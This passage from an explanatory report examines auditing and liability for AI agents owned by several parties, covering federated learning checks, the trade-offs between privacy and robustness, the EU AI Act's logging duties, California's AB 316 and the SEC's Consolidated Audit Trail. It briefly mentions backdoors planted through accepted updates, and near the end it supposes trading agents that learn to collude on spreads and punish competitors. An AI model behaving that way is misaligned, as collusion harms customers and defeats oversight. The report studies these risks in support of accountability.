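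VeilFL requires trust that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude, that the issuer is honest, that the log shows everyone the same history, and that the number of corrupt members in each committee stays below its threshold. Anyone can use the log to verify that two submissions share a pseudonym, but not to repeat a *PINE* check, so two dishonest servers could invent a rejection.

The number of faults that leads to identification must also be chosen carefully, because honest participants can reach it by accident. Suppose a software bug makes an honest hospital produce an oversized update in 1% of rounds, and the threshold is three faults. The hospital would have about an 88% chance of being identified within 500 rounds. The count restarts only when the organisers adopt a new policy, so a long project may need a higher threshold or regular resets.

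VeilFL does not cover harmful updates that fall within the *PINE* limit. If an accepted update later turns out to have planted a backdoor, the committees have no authority to trace it.

### What privacy and robustness cost in accuracy

Hiding individual updates doesn't stop the trained model from revealing private data. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise. Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, changing one record can raise the probability of any set of observed results by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ (about 1.11 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$), plus a small number $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

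Allouah and colleagues (2023) examine the drawbacks of this when some participants are also dishonest. Each of $n$ participants has $m$ records, and together they train a model with $d$ parameters. The server follows the protocol but tries to learn about the data, so each honest participant has to protect its own records. Up to $f$ participants, fewer than half, can send anything they like.

The error $\varrho$ is the amount by which the model's average loss on the honest participants' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues prove that

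$$\varrho \gtrsim \frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{fG^2}{n}$$

where $G$ measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The second is the extra cost of having both.

Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the first two terms four times as large, while doubling the number of records per participant cuts them to a quarter. The third term doesn't shrink with more records, so even with unlimited data, the server can't always distinguish an honest hospital with unusual patients from a dishonest one.

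The extra error from combining privacy with robustness can be small. The second term is $f/d$ times the first, so with ten dishonest participants and a million parameters, it is 1/100,000 of the error from privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly achieves the bound for a class of well-behaved loss functions, but its averaging rule has to examine every possible group of $n - f$ participants. With ten dishonest participants out of 100, there are about 17 trillion such groups. Faster rules such as the median have weaker guarantees, in which the second term is $d$ times as large.

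The proof of the lower bound uses a simple task, estimating an average, and applies only to very strict privacy. With 100 participants holding 1,000 records each, it requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007. The conflict also depends on distrust of the server. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness can reinforce each other when the server is trustworthy.

The 2025 paper by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan eases the conflict by relying on a weaker form of trust. In their algorithm, CafCor, every pair of participants shares a secret random seed and uses it to generate noise that one adds and the other subtracts. Participants can also add independent noise. The server receives each noisy update separately, so it can give less weight to outliers before averaging. Most of the paired noise cancels out in the average.

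Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main error terms are as follows.

| Trust assumption | Error |
|---|---|
| Participants trust nobody | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Pairs of participants share secret seeds (CafCor) | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Participants trust the server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

With 100 participants, five of them dishonest, CafCor's term is six times the trusted-server term, and the term without any trust is 100 times the trusted-server term. These formulas apply to protecting a participant's entire dataset, whereas the 2023 bound applies to protecting single records, so the two papers' terms aren't directly comparable.

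In tests with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits, matching ordinary training with a trusted server and no attack. Training without any trust reached roughly 30% at best. But the test used $\varepsilon = 27.8$, and $e^{27.8}$ is more than a trillion, so the formal privacy guarantee was very weak. The experiment shows that CafCor can tolerate noise and attacks at the same time, but not that it stays accurate under strict privacy.

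The noise also limits what an auditor can learn from the server's records. In both papers, keeping the same privacy guarantee over a whole training run requires the standard deviation of the noise to grow with the square root of the number of rounds. If it is 10 for a run of 100 rounds, the noise in the average of one participant's updates has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. A run of 400 rounds needs a standard deviation of 20, and $20/\sqrt{400}$ is also 1. Longer training therefore doesn't help the auditor detect a small, steady bias unless the participants reveal the noise they added.

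### Three ways to keep the records

A group of owners can send all their logs to a central party, keep them locally and open them if they suspect a problem, or rely on checks of totals and hidden updates.

| Arrangement | What an inquiry can trace | What autonomy remains | Whom the group has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full central logging | Decisions and messages across all owners, including harm that builds up slowly | Owners can act without approval, but the central party sees what they do | The central party and its security, and owners to report truthfully |
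| Local logs opened on suspicion | Decisions in the logs that the inquiry opens, if the owners have kept them | Owners keep their data private until an inquiry has grounds to open it | Owners to record truthfully, and whoever authorises access |
| Aggregate checks alone | Group results and failed checks, but seldom the source of an accepted update | Owners keep nearly all their data and decisions to themselves | The designers of the checks, and the servers or hardware that run them |

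Full central logging makes it much easier to join records and find patterns that no owner would notice. US financial regulators use it to monitor share trading, through the Consolidated Audit Trail. But central logging doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the records in time, as OpenAI's early response to the message board showed.

Opening local logs on suspicion is a reasonable compromise when owners publish fingerprints of their logs as they go, so that they can't change the contents after an incident. But nobody may suspect the right owner. The first search for transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry missed most of the attack, and gradual harm may raise no suspicion. Opening a few logs at random helps, but slowly. If an inspector opens 2% of the logs each month, a faulty agent has about a 22% chance of being inspected within a year.

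Aggregate checks work best when a single accepted update can do little damage. They are a poor basis for assigning blame because most are designed to hide the evidence that would identify who was responsible.

### The case for local autonomy

Local control keeps a system running when the central server fails. If a traffic junction can choose its own signal phases, a broken network connection at the town hall doesn't stop traffic. A rule that forbids a junction to act without a central record would remove this advantage. A junction that writes 100 bytes every ten seconds produces about 26 MB a month, so it can store its records during an outage and send them later.

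Autonomy also protects owners from a central party that abuses its access. The attacks on enclaves show that an operator can bias a model or expose one participant's data just by choosing whose updates to include. A central party that can also change agents' rewards or policies, like the supervisor in Alqithami's framework, has even more power. An auditor can be allowed to read records without being given control over the agents, and a group should keep these powers separate where it can.

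Owners can use privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, or fail to keep any records. A right to keep data local should therefore come with a duty to record decisions and keep those records for a set time.

The best arrangement depends on who owns the agents. A town that owns all its signals has little reason not to collect their phases and vehicle counts centrally, though it can leave the video at the junctions. Rival firms have a stronger case for keeping their own logs and giving only the fingerprints to a regulator, which can open the logs when it has grounds. Hospitals can use secure aggregation during training, but each should also keep its own updates and masks, encrypted, in case of a later inquiry. If all three hospitals in the example delete these records, the server's record of 83, 11 and 51 won't show which hospital sent the 40.

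## Legal duties to keep records across many parties

Some owners may keep such records only if the law requires them to. The EU's AI Act requires certain AI systems to produce logs, and a Californian statute stops the companies behind an AI system from using its autonomy as a defence in court. Both leave gaps when agents from several companies act together. US regulators went further in share trading and ordered competing firms to report to one shared record.

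### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the dispatch of emergency services and safety components for managing road traffic. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A learning traffic signal could therefore fall under the Act, but a program that sets prices for an ordinary shop normally wouldn't.

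A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. For the signal at junction 7, the duty falls on whichever party stores the logs, the maker or the town. A lawsuit over the delayed ambulance might not begin until the seventh month, when the logs could already have been deleted.

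The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other providers have to judge for themselves which events are relevant. The maker of a traffic signal might leave out operator approvals, which investigators would need to examine the six-minute red.

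The Act also has few provisions on learning. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial safety assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, so a provider that had planned for continued learning wouldn't normally have to treat each ten-second update as one. Article 12 doesn't mention policy versions or training data, so a log might satisfy it without preserving the policy that kept the ambulance waiting. It also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident.

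### A request that passes through three firms

Suppose an ambulance service uses a dispatch agent from firm X. This agent asks firm Y's route-planning agent for the fastest way out of a side street, and firm Y's agent asks firm Z's traffic signal at junction 7 for a green light. Firm X uses priority 1 for its most urgent requests, but firm Z uses 1 for its least urgent. Firm Y's agent passes on the number unchanged, so the signal treats the ambulance's request as least urgent.

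| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm X, dispatch | 17:49, asked firm Y for a route, priority 1 |
| Firm Y, route planning | None |
| Firm Z, junction 7 | 17:50, request from firm Y, priority 1, phase unchanged |

The agents of firms X and Z could both count as high-risk, but general route planning isn't on the high-risk list, so firm Y may have no duty to log anything. The two surviving log entries look normal because each agent did what its maker intended. If firm Y's agent had also sent junction 7 requests for buses and vans in that minute, the investigator couldn't tell which request concerned the ambulance.

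Extending the Act to firm Y wouldn't fully solve this. The duties apply to each system and to its provider and deployer, and Article 12 doesn't require different firms to use the same number for a request. An investigator could therefore be unable to link the firms' logs, even if all three firms kept complete logs of their own agents.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs of work shared between people and AI aren't enough to comply with Article 12. These logs typically cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of oversight. If regulators accepted this reading, firm X might already have to record what it delegated and to whom. But Article 12 requires logging only for events "relevant for" its stated aims, so a narrower reading is possible.

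### AB 316 and the missing defendant

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from claiming as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presents the law as a simple way to keep companies accountable as the technology develops.

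Under the statute, the maker of junction 7's signal couldn't escape liability just by showing that the signal had learned on its own, after installation, to hold long reds. But the statute still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the maker could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen what the signal would learn from the town's traffic.

In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, argues that AB 316 assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. When three companies' systems interact, she writes, the law doesn't specify which of them loses the defence. This seems slightly off, because the wording covers any defendant whose AI allegedly caused the harm, which could be all three. But her underlying point holds, because each firm can accept that autonomy is no defence and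 then blame the other two, and the statute has no rule for dividing liability between them.

She thinks older legal doctrines don't settle the matter either. Product liability law distinguishes the company that assembles a product from the makers of its components, but here firm X's agent, rather than firm X itself, chose firm Y's agent as a component, and did so while running. An employer is responsible for workers who act on its authority, but it's unclear who authorised firm Y's agent to contact junction 7. The ambulance service may not know that firm Y was involved. A court could treat the three firms as jointly responsible, but to divide the fault it would need to know what their agents exchanged.

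One lawsuit gives a limited indication of how courts might treat several companies behind the same system. An opinion piece on the news site Observer describes the case of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to an AI companion for months before he took his own life. His mother sued both Character Technologies, the chatbot's operator, and Google. Google hadn't operated the chatbot but had allegedly contributed technology to it, and the judge allowed claims against both companies to proceed. The companies settled in January 2026, so the case set no precedent. It also involved only one chatbot, so nobody had to trace a request from one company's agent to another's.

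### A duty to record every handoff

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record each time one agent passes work to another. The record would identify the agent and its developer, and include the agent's instructions and output. Every agent would also need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. Some of the groundwork exists, but no law yet requires companies to use it. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, has published conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool calls, and the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a research priority.

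She also suggests several options for a rule to divide liability. Suppose the damages in the ambulance case are $1 million, and a court puts 20% of the fault on firm X, 50% on firm Y and 30% on firm Z. If firm Y is bankrupt, the victim would receive only $500,000 under proportional fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim could recover the whole sum from firm X or firm Z. A third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, probably firm X, is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

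Joint and several liability is the best of these for a victim who can't obtain the records, because recovery doesn't depend on dividing the fault exactly. It also gives each firm a reason to record handoffs, since a firm that has paid the full sum needs evidence to claim part of it back. But like the group penalties in Holmstrom's teams, it can make a careful firm pay for another's mistake. The presumption against firm X may require a record of who asked whom to identify the coordinating agent, because firm Y's agent also delegated work.

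Companies have good reason to resist shared records. The *Observer* article points out that a record of a handoff also shows who is to blame, so every firm in a chain may prefer a log that covers only its own actions. The article predicts that a shared standard will take a long time, since healthcare has been standardising patient records for decades. It also predicts that large customers will require handoff records in their contracts before legislators require them by law, as insurers and buyers did with aircraft maintenance records. Contract terms could work between the ambulance service and firm X, but they are less likely to reach firm Y, which has no contract with the ambulance service.

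Even a perfect handoff log would record only firm Y's unchanged "1", not influence through traffic queues or market prices. A learning agent's latest behaviour may also have been shaped by training on its owner's data, rather than by its developer. An identity standard for such agents would therefore have to include the owner and the policy version as well as the developer.

Mandatory records would also expose private information, such as where the ambulance picked up its patient. Srinivasan discusses neither this loss of privacy nor what the logging would cost small companies. Share trading provides evidence on both.

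### The flash crash and Rule 613

On 6 May 2010, a collapse in US share prices erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes before prices recovered, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Much of the trading was automated, and it took place on many exchanges that kept separate records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US futures regulator published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later. That time included analysis, so it is only a rough guide to how long the data took to assemble.

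At the time, regulators could request trading data from brokers through a system called electronic blue sheets, and some markets had their own audit trails. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error. The records came in different formats and sometimes had no common field by which to match them, which is also the problem with the logs of firms X and Z.

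In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, but they did not report the system fully in place until July 2024, 14 years after the 2010 flash crash.

### What each firm reports

Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, create, send on, change, cancel or execute an order. A central processor links these reports into a single history of the order. Suppose a broker receives an order for 1,000 shares and sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The broker reports receiving the order and sending each part. Each exchange reports receiving its part and later executing it. The history then contains seven linked reports from three firms.

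The sender and the receiver both report each handoff, so if one firm leaves it out, the other's report reveals the gap. Under a similar rule, firm Y would have had to report both the ambulance request it received and the one it sent to junction 7.

Linking the reports has still proved difficult. A broker may combine several customers' orders and send them to the market as one *representative order*. In January 2026, the SEC gave firms until 31 January 2028 to meet certain requirements for linking representative orders to the customers' orders, as Learn Laws reports in *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026). The SEC also relaxed the next-day deadline for linking orders, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*. An agent that merges requests from many others would create the same linking problem.

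### Volume and cost

| | Expectation in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the 2025 budget, about $156 million in the 2026 budget |

The system processed more than ten times as many records as its designers expected. Options trading accounts for part of the growth. The options market produced about 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 243.8 billion by March 2025.

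Each record cost less to store and process than planned. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records, while the 2016 estimates imply about $3.80. However, nobody had limited how many records automated traders could generate.

A town would generate far fewer records. If 1,000 traffic signals each sent one every ten seconds, they would produce about 3.2 billion a year, which would cost around $5,000 at the CAT's 2025 rate. A small system would pay more per record because it would spread its fixed costs over fewer of them, but the number of records alone wouldn't prevent a town from keeping them.

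The SEC and the exchanges have since cut costs. An amendment the SEC approved in March 2026 was expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025) mentions another proposal, to exclude quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Excluding quotes can make automated trading harder to investigate, because a trading program's quotes are the record of how it behaved when no trade took place.

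### Privacy objections

The CAT was originally meant to identify the customers behind orders. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that supported a legal challenge, calls it "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector" in *Victory for liberty*. FINRA defends the CAT as essential to market oversight in a comment letter to the SEC (2026). CNA reports that the SEC has used CAT data to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme in which traders exploited advance knowledge of others' orders.

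The SEC gradually withdrew the requirement to report personal data. It exempted social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete such data already stored in the trail.

Investigators can still follow a customer's orders under a code, but they have to use other sources, including electronic blue sheets, to identify the customer. Like the two-stage system in *VeilFL*, this practical compromise between surveillance and anonymity lets investigators look for a pattern before they learn a name. It adds a step to every inquiry that needs a name.

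### The courts and the SEC's plan to take over

The courts have dealt mainly with who should pay for the CAT. On 25 July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit overturned the SEC's 2023 funding order but left the CAT in place. The National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) explains that the order had let the exchanges and FINRA pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system, and that it had relied on an outdated economic analysis. A group of AI companies could easily separate control from payment in the same way if its largest members decided what everyone had to log and the others paid for it.

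The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities also challenged the new funding model that the SEC approved in March 2026. In May, the industry association SIFMA asked to support their case and their request to suspend the order (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026). A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all. In February 2026, the court extended a pause in that case until 15 July.

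On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. It would repeal Rule 613 and have brokers and exchanges report much the same data directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the trail necessary, but thinks that sharing its management among 29 owners has made it hard to run. Congress would fund the trail, and the SEC would recover the money through fees that are likely to be passed on to brokers and their customers.

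The SEC's proposal would require firms to keep records of what they reported for at least three years, six times the AI Act's usual minimum. It would also extend some rules on synchronising clocks to the exchanges. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the existing reporting duties remain in force in the meantime.

### What the trail would miss about a learning agent

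The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows that a regulator can make competitors report their actions in a common format, including both sides of each handoff. This was much easier because the SEC already supervised the brokers and exchanges and could require them to take part, whereas no regulator has a comparable list of everyone who runs an AI agent.

The trail also records orders, but not the policies that produced them or the training behind those policies. Suppose two firms' trading agents had learned to keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, and to punish any narrowing of the gap, much as Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents punished price cuts. The trail would contain every quote from both firms, so an investigator could see the gaps widen together over months, which neither firm's own log would show. But the investigator would still need a saved copy of an agent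 to find a threat that was never carried out.

A similar trail for learning agents could add a 32-byte fingerprint of the current policy to each record. For 1,000 signals that report every ten seconds, the fingerprints would take up about 0.28 GB a day. Owners could keep their policies, and an investigator could check that the copy an owner handed over was the one in use at 17:54. The law would also need to require owners to keep either the policy itself or the inputs to its updates. Rule 613 contains no such duty, and Article 12 doesn't state one explicitly.
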